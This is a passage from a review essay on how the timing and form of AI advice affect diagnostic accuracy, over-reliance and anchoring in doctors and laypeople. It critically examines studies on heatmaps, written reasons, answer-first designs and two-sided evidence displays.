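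Having the radiologist record her answer first ensures that she forms it without the AI, but it gives her no new reason to keep it once the AI disagrees. The planted errors were plausible because they were only one category off, so a radiologist who respected the AI could easily doubt her own rating rather than the AI's.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a recorded reading after seeing an AI's. Their reasons were split fairly evenly among an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A second opinion is meant to make clinicians recheck the image for findings they overlooked, but changing a reading out of greater trust in the AI is deference, which recording an answer beforehand does not prevent.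 When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

Even clinicians who read an image correctly may follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding on the patient's care. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents invented breast-imaging cases with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate.

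Heatmaps roughly halved both rates in the mammography study, though the true effect may be smaller. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong AI rating shown first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, rather than the observed 17.8%. If the heatmap session came last, as the order of the conditions suggests, the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice, which could also have reduced their errors. The least experienced readers made the most errors in both orders, but six readers, two at each level of experience, are too few to show much about who benefits.

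In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece, Pesapane still advises radiologists to form their own reading first and calls this the least demanding protection available against anchoring. But in his own study, radiologists who did so abandoned a correct reading in about a third of the altered cases.

### Two studies in which AI-first was more accurate

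Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, compared the two orders in experiments on knee scans and heart tracings, both with simulated AIs. Twelve radiologists each read 240 knee scans, half in each order. For the heart tracings, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 cases. The researchers randomly assigned 23 of these readers to see the AI's answer first and 21 to answer before seeing it. The figures in brackets are for cases with an explanation, which was a heatmap for the scans and text for the tracings.

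| Share of correct diagnoses | Unaided | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans (AI 80% right), less experienced | 77% | 84% (73%) | 81% (83%) |
| Knee scans (AI 80% right), more experienced | 81% | 85% (80%) | 85% (86%) |
| Heart tracings (AI 70% right), novices | 45% | 63% (67%) | 83% (82%) |
| Heart tracings (AI 70% right), experts | 66% | 68% (69%) | 82% (82%) |

Participants who saw the AI's answer first were significantly more accurate in both experiments, but in the knee experiment this advantage depended on the heatmaps. Without heatmaps, radiologists who answered first did as well as or better than those who saw the AI's answer first. Heatmaps lowered accuracy for radiologists who had already answered, the opposite of their effect in the mammography study. In the heart-tracing experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer first were much more accurate with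 or without an explanation.

The AI's accuracy doesn't explain why these results differ from those of the mammography study. The mammography researchers altered 30% of their AI's ratings, so it can't have been right much more than 70% of the time, about the same as the AI for heart tracings. The knee AI was slightly more accurate than that, but only about as accurate as the radiologists who used it.

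The AI's accuracy also can't fully explain the heart-tracing result. The AI was more accurate than the novices and slightly more accurate than the experts, so following it more would have helped both groups. But someone who always followed it would have scored 70%, and the AI-first readers scored over 80%, so they must have rejected a fair number of its errors. To reach 82%, a reader who accepted all 14 of the AI's right answers would also have had to correctly read two or three of the six tracings it got wrong.

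The difference in which cases the researchers counted explains more. The mammography figures cover only cases with wrong advice, where the AI could only do harm, while Cabitza and colleagues counted all cases. If seeing the AI first makes people follow more of its advice, good and bad, they will do worse when the advice is wrong but can still do better across all cases. The mammography study also found similar rates in both orders, so it doesn't contradict Cabitza and colleagues about which order is better.

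Cabitza and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of AI-first, neither of which they tested. Doctors who have recorded an answer may defend it, and the AI's answer may replace a gut reaction, leaving doctors free to reason about the case. In the experiment on heart tracings, the AI was right on the first five cases by design, which may have led doctors to trust it early on, and the researchers measured unaided accuracy only in the group that answered first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, AI-first did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance.

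Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues advise hospitals to have doctors answer first when they introduce an AI, and for short periods at regular intervals afterwards. Hospitals can then check whether their doctors are losing skills and whether the AI is improving their decisions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* likewise recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong. The software should hide the first decision from the AI, which might otherwise copy it.

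### Giving reasons and considering the opposite

A doctor can record "pneumonia" in a few seconds, but writing out the reasons takes longer. Bach and colleagues built a prototype of the Danish eye-screening software that asked for more than an answer, and showed it to six ophthalmologists. The prototype hid the AI's labels until the doctor had entered her own assessment, and the next step depended on both the assessment and the labels.

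| | AI finds lesions | AI finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds something abnormal | She writes her reasons, then sees the AI's marks | She writes her reasons, then learns that the AI found nothing |
| Doctor finds nothing | She sees the AI's marks and can reconsider | A banner tells her that the AI found nothing either |

The main objection was time. One ophthalmologist said that with all the time in the world this would be the best way to work, but that "efficiency is king today". Two relied on the colour labels to get through healthy patients quickly and would lose that shortcut. If each patient has ten images and each image takes ten extra seconds, hiding the labels could add about 100 seconds to their review of each patient whose images are all green. The other four didn't mind, because they ignored the AI or looked at it only after the original images.

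The Danish hospital introduced its AI partly to make screening faster, and requiring every doctor to do a full reading first removes much of that benefit. In the veterinary study, recording answers first took no extra time, but the radiologists had to go through the same findings in either order.

The ophthalmologists least liked being asked to give reasons. They already describe abnormalities in the patient's record, so giving reasons felt like doing the same work twice. One said, "From an efficiency point of view—no thanks". Another saw some value in sharing the reasons so that colleagues could learn from each other's thinking.

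The prompt to reconsider, which Bach and colleagues call "consider the opposite", was more popular. Four of the six participants thought it would do the most to keep them from missing something. But five said it made the AI seem to be fact-checking them. Some welcomed that, while one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive and said he would accept it only from a more capable AI. Three doubted that their diagnoses could become more accurate. These are opinions about a prototype, and nobody measured whether the prompts improved diagnosis.

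Prompts would be easier to defend if they appeared only where they were likely to help. Bach and colleagues suggest turning prompts on periodically. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. If a prompt takes 30 seconds, showing it in all 1,000 invented cases would take over eight hours, while showing it in a tenth of them would take 50 minutes.

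The prototype also has a gap in the bottom right cell of the table, where the doctor and the AI both find nothing. The doctor doesn't have to give reasons or reconsider, and the banner reassures her. Bach and colleagues added this reassurance because ophthalmologists had said they found agreement comforting. In the case of the tumour with a green label, the banner would have reassured a doctor who had missed the tumour.

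A stricter version would ask the doctor to argue against her own answer before she sees the AI's. In the invented case, she would have to write the best reason to doubt pneumonia, which might lead her to examine the calf. If she suspected a clot instead, she would probably write down the fever and yellow phlegm, even if the AI was about to agree with her. Unlike a prompt that appears only after a disagreement, this one could expose errors she shares with the AI. But it depends on her thinking of the counter-evidence, and a doctor who hasn't noticed the calf may write something trivial to get past the screen. Bach and colleagues cite research outside AI in which considering the opposite reduced anchoring, but their own prototype has the doctor react to the AI's finding rather than come up with an argument herself.

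### Agreeing less or reading more

Any of these designs could change how often people agree with an AI without changing what they read. Buçinca and colleagues measured choices, Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement and total time, and Cabitza and colleagues measured accuracy and reliance. The mammography study counted decisions that followed wrong ratings. None of these studies measured whether waiting or recording an answer made people read more disconfirming information. The eye-tracking study found that readers searched the image less when the AI missed a cancer, but it didn't test whether recording an answer first would have prevented this.

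The meal experiment shows why changes in agreement are hard to interpret. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so a careful reader could find the omission by comparing its ingredient list with the photograph. Forcing may have led more people to make that comparison, but people who had answered first could also avoid the AI's error by keeping their own answer without reading anything.

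Even someone who reads the whole explanation may see little evidence against the AI's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision. A 30-second delay might make the doctor read the AI's three findings for a clot more carefully, but if the designers left out evidence against a clot, such as the fever, she won't find it on the screen however long she waits.

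Researchers could test whether recording a first judgement changes how doctors read the AI's arguments by running the gaze study proposed earlier and having only a random half of the doctors enter a diagnosis before they see the arguments.

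## Choosing the form of the explanation

A doctor can use only the information that designers put in an explanation, even if she reads every line. In the invented case, the AI could present its suggestion of a clot to the doctor in at least six forms.

| Form | What she might see | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer with confidence | "Pulmonary embolism, 70%" | Nothing about this patient |
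| Written reasons | A paragraph on why a clot fits | Any specific fact in it |
| Heatmap | Colour over part of the X-ray | Whether that part matters for the diagnosis |
| Similar cases | Three earlier patients who had clots | How closely they resemble her patient |
| Ranked alternatives | Clot, pneumonia, heart failure | Whether she has considered each one |
| Reasons linked to checkable evidence | "Calf swollen", with a link to the nurse's note | The note, and the calf itself |

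Any of these can persuade her to follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. A better form would help her verify the answer, so that she follows it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An experiment can separate the two effects only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported better accuracy with explanations, but all its advice was correct, so a purely persuasive explanation would have improved accuracy just as much.

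Persuasion can still raise average accuracy if the AI is right often enough. A persuasive form pays off when

**AI's accuracy > loss when the AI is wrong ÷ (gain when it is right + loss when it is wrong)**

If written reasons raise people's accuracy by six percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by nine when it is wrong, they improve overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than 60% of the time. A form of explanation that helps people check the AI's answer has no such threshold, because it raises accuracy in both cases.

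### Four forms in one skin-disease study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared AI answers presented with no explanation, a heatmap, similar images or written reasons. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The similar images always had the same diagnosis as the AI's answer, so they could never provide evidence against that answer. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the reasons.

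| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the effects of written reasons as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These figures are percentage points. A rise of 13.4 points on ten images and a fall of 21.1 points on two average to the overall rise of about 7.7 points, which the researchers' statistical model gives as 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Laypeople got about 70% right without help, so a relative rise of 13% would have been only about nine points.

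Of the four forms, those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed in how persuasive they were. Compared with the bare answer, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the advice was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with other AIs, written reasons would raise laypeople's overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

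A gain in overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. Averaged over the four forms, AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas, which are more dangerous to get wrong.

Laypeople had trouble judging the quality of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, written reasons still beat heatmaps by 12 points and similar images by nine. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, with the written explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson could look at the mole and agree, without knowing that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

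### What the study shows about doctors

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 images of various skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of images. Seeing just the AI's answer raised that by 25.8 percentage points, while seeing the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7.

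Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. They did in this sample, but the 8.1-point difference has a confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons. The difference isn't statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also notes, so the study gives no firm reason to take explanations away from doctors.

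When the AI was wrong, no form of explanation changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, and doctors probably are harder to mislead about skin disease than laypeople. But physicians who get 11.5% right have little accuracy to lose, while the laypeople started at about 70%. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician followed bad advice by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

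To compare levels of expertise on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students, and a higher share of them were "deferential". The label applies to anyone whose correct answers all came on images that the AI also got right. It partly reflects skill, because a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would also be wrong on all two or three images the AI got wrong about three times in four, and so would usually get the label. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI.

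Written reasons may also have helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, however, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. Better-calibrated confidence is useful even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order a test or call a colleague.

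Xu and colleagues also varied the order, with some participants answering before they saw the AI's answer and others seeing it first, then reconsidering with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, and the differences of half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians could be due to chance. The researchers still conclude that showing the AI first makes people more deferential. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 points higher on average, but not significantly so after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, when the AI gave written reasons, but this amounts to only three or four people because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups. Columbia DBMI calls the order effect a weak point in doctors' resilience, which is a strong claim to base on so few physicians.

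### Why wrong answers come with good reasons

Khanna and colleagues attribute the persuasive effect to how language models produce text. A model generates reasons from the details of the case whether or not its answer is right, so the reasons for a wrong answer are as fluent as those for a right one. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain something they are unsure of, and listeners notice. Readers judge AI text the same way, even though its fluency doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

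In their experiment, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital worked through 15 cases. For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o with or without reasons, and divided the points again. Accuracy here means the share a student gave to the correct drug. GPT-4o recommended the correct drug about 73% of the time.

Reasons raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI's advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. With effects of this size, reasons raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. The abstract of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a rise of 4.3 points and a fall of 4.6, but the draft's results table and the revised paper both give 6.3 and 4.9.

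The draft also breaks the results down by the student's first judgement. These are the two situations in which advice can do the most good or harm:

| Share given to the correct drug | Before the AI | After a bare answer | After an answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |

The answer alone accounted for most of the effect in both rows. When students started out right and the AI was wrong, the answer alone caused a drop of 44 points and the reasons caused a further 14, so leaving out the reasons would have avoided only about a quarter of the drop.

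Khanna and colleagues measured students' over-reliance on an AI from how far its advice moved their probability estimates. Suppose a student puts 40% on a drug, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. By Bayes' rule, she should go up to about 88%. If she goes up to 95% instead, she is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time. On average, students given right advice treated the AI as if it were right 88% of the time when the advice came with reasons and 84% when it didn't. For wrong advice, the figures were 79% and 76%. Reasons therefore raised reliance by about four points when the AI was right and three when it was wrong, so they did very little to help students tell right advice from wrong.

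It is slightly unfair to call all of this "over-reliance". Written reasons can teach a student new facts about a drug, which is a good reason to move further towards the AI's answer than the answer alone would justify. But this doesn't justify the larger shifts some students made towards a wrong drug.

Showing the AI's uncertainty gave students some protection against wrong advice. Half of them saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and the rest saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students assigned 18.2% to the correct drug if they saw probabilities and 10.4% if they saw a single recommendation. Adding reasons lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, which cut the advantage of probabilities by nearly half. Khanna and colleagues think that reasons turn an uncertain answer into a convincing story. They suggest showing explanations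 only when the AI is very confident, which would help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

The balance of benefit and harm from explanations can be worse for beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

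### One answer, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

Longer reasoning seemed to help in one experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a single answer with little or no reasoning, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

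| | Cases where the AI's first answer was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. It may have helped compared with the ranked list, but the table shows no sign that it helped compared with the single answer, since radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with both.

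GPT-4's diagnoses also differed between formats, and they were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the AI's answer and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single answer, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. However, this comparison leaves out cases where the format changed the AI's answer, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. It's unclear how much the radiologists gained from reading the steps, because asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answer even if doctors never see the reasoning.

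The ranked list's failure is more surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years now had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4's list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and omitted melanoma, whereas its step-by-step answer reached melanoma partly from the long-standing blindness. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others.

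That may be right, but radiologists may have done poorly with the list's wrong advice for another reason. Each format produced errors on different cases, and some of the list's errors may have been near misses that were hard to reject. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, so a radiologist who stopped at the first line would have missed it.

### Text, heatmaps and both together

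People may catch more of an AI's errors with a form of explanation they like less. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not radiologists, assessed an AI's suggested finding on each of 80 chest X-rays. They saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a text explanation added, 20 with a heatmap added and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in each set.

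Across all cases, no form led to significantly better accuracy than another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with text alone scored 7.3 points lower than those with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points lower than those with a heatmap alone. Participants still liked text best, so a hospital that chose the form by staff preference would probably get the one that misled staff most. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both made the same number of errors.

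Text explanations could mislead people even when they were mostly correct. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from the AI's answer. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung, for example, even if the AI names the wrong disease. When the answer was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, people with text agreed with the AI about ten points more often than people with no explanation.

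Combining text and heatmaps worked best when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the answer, the combination tended to do harm. Its value therefore depends on the AI explaining its mistakes badly, as the small model in this experiment often did. A newer language model writes more convincingly, so its mistakes may be harder to catch this way.

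In a 2023 trial with 457 hospital clinicians, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps did not stop biased AI from making clinicians less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. The clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, and without AI they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised that by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also built biased AIs, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice cut accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, the latter according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

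The heatmaps had revealed the bias by highlighting bone or body fat, which are not evidence of pneumonia or heart failure. But to use that clue, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what drove the prediction, notice that they are in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. Most heatmaps lack even that clue, because a wrong diagnosis can be based on the right part of the image. In the invented case, colour over the shadow at the base of the right lung would be consistent with both a clot and pneumonia.

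The other results for clinicians are mixed. In the mammography study described earlier, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed planted errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap could be due to chance. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that more explanation did not always improve the diagnoses of 28 clinicians who work with breast cancer.

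The gain in accuracy that Chanda and colleagues found was uneven: 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier experiment with similar explanations, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that they raised dermatologists' trust and confidence but not their accuracy.

### Explanations that send readers back to the image

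An explanation can also tell readers what to look for, so that they can check for themselves whether it is there. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses. They judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, and an AI's answer was wrong for six. Half of the participants had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card naming a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis.

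| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze moves between the AI's answer and the image, per X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the image | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the AI's answer without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Correctly rejected the AI's answer | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card also led to more gaze moves when the AI was right, but the increase was only about half as large on the study's logarithmic scale. A designer would hope for this difference, because a reader has reason to look again when the card describes a blunted corner and the X-ray shows a sharp one, but can move on when the two match.

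However, the share of time that participants spent on the image did not change, although they took longer over the whole decision. The extra gaze moves could mean that they were comparing the answer with the image or that they were confused.

More checking also did little to improve their decisions. Each group faced 168 wrong answers, and the percentages correspond to 95 correct rejections with the card and 86 without it. Han and colleagues don't treat that difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card, participants accepted more than two in five of the wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. The AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, so those images may have been unusually hard, although the researchers adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty.

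Two other studies offer weak evidence that explanations can expose wrong answers. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. With explanations, their confidence fell more after wrong advice and rose more after right advice than it did with the AI's answer alone. This pattern would be expected if participants used the explanations to check the advice, but the estimates were very imprecise. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that laypeople reading radiology reports sometimes moved from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report.

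Checkable reasons work only if someone checks them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Doctors have more at stake than someone searching the web, but they would still have to click a link to see the nurse's note. Showing the relevant line of the note next to the reason would remove that step.

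Checking the AI's reasons doesn't show whether its diagnosis is right either. In the invented case, all three findings the AI gives for a clot are true, and the doctor could confirm them all in a patient who turns out to have pneumonia. Checking would reveal if the AI had made up the swollen calf, but not if it had given the calf too much weight or left out the fever.

### Accountability and learning

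Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations have purposes besides making decisions more accurate. A patient who agrees to blood thinners may want to know why a machine suggested them, and a hospital that investigates a death needs to find out what went wrong. As Khanna and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. On this view, a hospital should keep explanations even if they don't help doctors diagnose.

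The heatmaps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues support the reply. They did not stop the biased AI from misleading clinicians, but an engineer who went through a hundred of them would soon notice that the AI was diagnosing pneumonia from bones. The engineer has time and many cases to compare. A hospital could store such explanations for audits without showing them to doctors during a shift.

The reply is weaker when the explanation consists of written reasons. Accountability requires a record of what produced the answer, and fluent text may not be one. In the skin-disease study, one model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so readers could not learn from the text why the first model had chosen melanoma. Even when a single model writes out its reasoning before answering, the written steps don't always match the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues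 conclude that step-by-step reasoning undermines the accountability and informed consent it is supposed to serve, because it appears to show how the system reached its answer. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all.

That goes too far for a doctor with a patient in front of her. If the model says "the calf is swollen", she can look at the calf to see whether that's true, however the model produced the sentence. She needs reasons that she can check against the patient, and it matters less to her whether they reflect the model's workings. For an investigator, it matters more that the reasons reflect the model's workings than that they can be checked against the patient. Lack and colleagues offer an argument, supported partly by anecdotes about people deferring to AI, but no experiment of their own, so they can't show that doctors would do better without reasons.

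The case for learning has been tested less. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of medical students. One followed students who used AI under supervision and relied on their own reports of the results, and the other was the trial by Teng and colleagues. Students can feel that they have learned from a clear explanation when they haven't. A student who learns from a wrong explanation may repeat the mistake with later patients.

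The Kenyan clinics provide some indirect evidence that explanations teach, since clinicians with AI Consult came to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place. But those clinicians also had coaching, and nobody compared alerts with and without reasons. To test this, researchers could spend several weeks giving one group of students only the AI's answers and another group the answers with reasons, then have both groups diagnose new patients without AI.

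## Presenting the evidence on both sides

Most of the explanations described so far give reasons for the AI's answer, so a doctor who agrees with that answer may see no evidence against it. Some designers therefore show counter-evidence regardless of what the doctor believes. The table applies four of their designs to the invented case.

| Design | If the doctor suspects pneumonia | If she suspects a clot |
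|---|---|---|
| A case for each answer, with no verdict | One panel gives the case for a clot (heart rate, calf, oxygen) and another the case for pneumonia (fever, phlegm) | The same two panels |
| Evidence on a diagnosis she picks | She picks pneumonia and sees the fever in favour and the calf against | She picks a clot and sees the calf in favour and the fever against |
| A critic of the AI | The AI suggests a clot, and the critic objects that fever and yellow phlegm fit pneumonia | The same suggestion and objection |
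| Labelled comparison cases, with no answer | Similar earlier patients, some with pneumonia and some with clots | The same kinds of patients |

Any of these gives the doctor the counter-evidence, which she would have to come up with herself if she were given a "consider the opposite" prompt. The critic's argument contradicts her view only when she agrees with the AI. If she suspects pneumonia, the argument supports her diagnosis.

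### Labelled cases in place of an answer

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested comparison cases on 16 orthopaedic doctors, ten spine specialists and six still in training. Each doctor looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine and recorded a diagnosis for each. The software then showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's diagnosis and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor could then revise her answer.

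The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but this could easily be chance, since 16 coin tosses would split 11 to 5 or more unevenly about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming a gain this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

Of the 61 diagnoses that were wrong at first, 50 stayed wrong. The study design may have contributed to this, because every doctor saw twice as many cases that matched her first judgement as cases that opposed it. For example, a doctor who suspected pneumonia would see two patients with pneumonia and one with a clot.

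The researchers conclude that the doctors became more confident, but this result is weak too. Confidence rose about twice as often as it fell, but the average rise wasn't statistically significant. Greater confidence also has a downside when most of the mistakes remain. The trainees found the cases more useful than the specialists did, although six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the trainees did.

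Comparison cases can also mislead. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see on plain images, and the closest matches came from patients without a fracture. This is a general weakness of the method, because an X-ray with a barely visible fracture looks a lot like a normal one. The study recorded the doctors' diagnoses and ratings but not where they looked, so it is only an assumption that they studied the opposing case.

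Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, used labelled images differently. Their tool shows the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. Physicians using the tool are supposed to accept the diagnosis only if their patient's X-ray resembles these examples. The researchers tested it with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, who each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The AI's diagnosis was correct for two-thirds of the X-rays.

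| Physicians' accuracy | X-rays the AI got right | X-rays the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's answer | 64% | 27% |
| AI's answer with an optional heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI's answer with four labelled images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with labelled images, but that figure matches their results only for the X-rays the AI got right. The accuracy over all the X-rays, calculated from their table, is about 55%, compared with 52% for the AI's answer alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the images may have added nothing.

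The four images gave no visible protection when the AI was wrong. All of them show the AI's diagnosis, so the display isn't really two-sided. A reader might notice that her patient's X-ray doesn't match, but she sees no examples of what else it could be. Adding four images of the next most likely diagnosis would fix that. The study didn't measure how long anyone looked at the images.

### A case for each answer, with no verdict

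In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), the doctor acts as a judge who hears two opposing arguments. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult spine X-rays, first alone and then with two heatmaps, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other showing evidence against it. The software didn't indicate which was right.

Experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Confidence also rose, particularly on those cases. Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because two opposing heatmaps are a lot to interpret at once, though the study didn't test that explanation.

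The result for experienced doctors is promising but fragile. It comes from only some of the 16 participants and only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If researchers test four subgroups and there is no real effect in any of them, at least one will pass that threshold about one time in five. All the doctors also saw each X-ray twice, and no comparison group took a second look without heatmaps, so some of the gain could have come from looking again.

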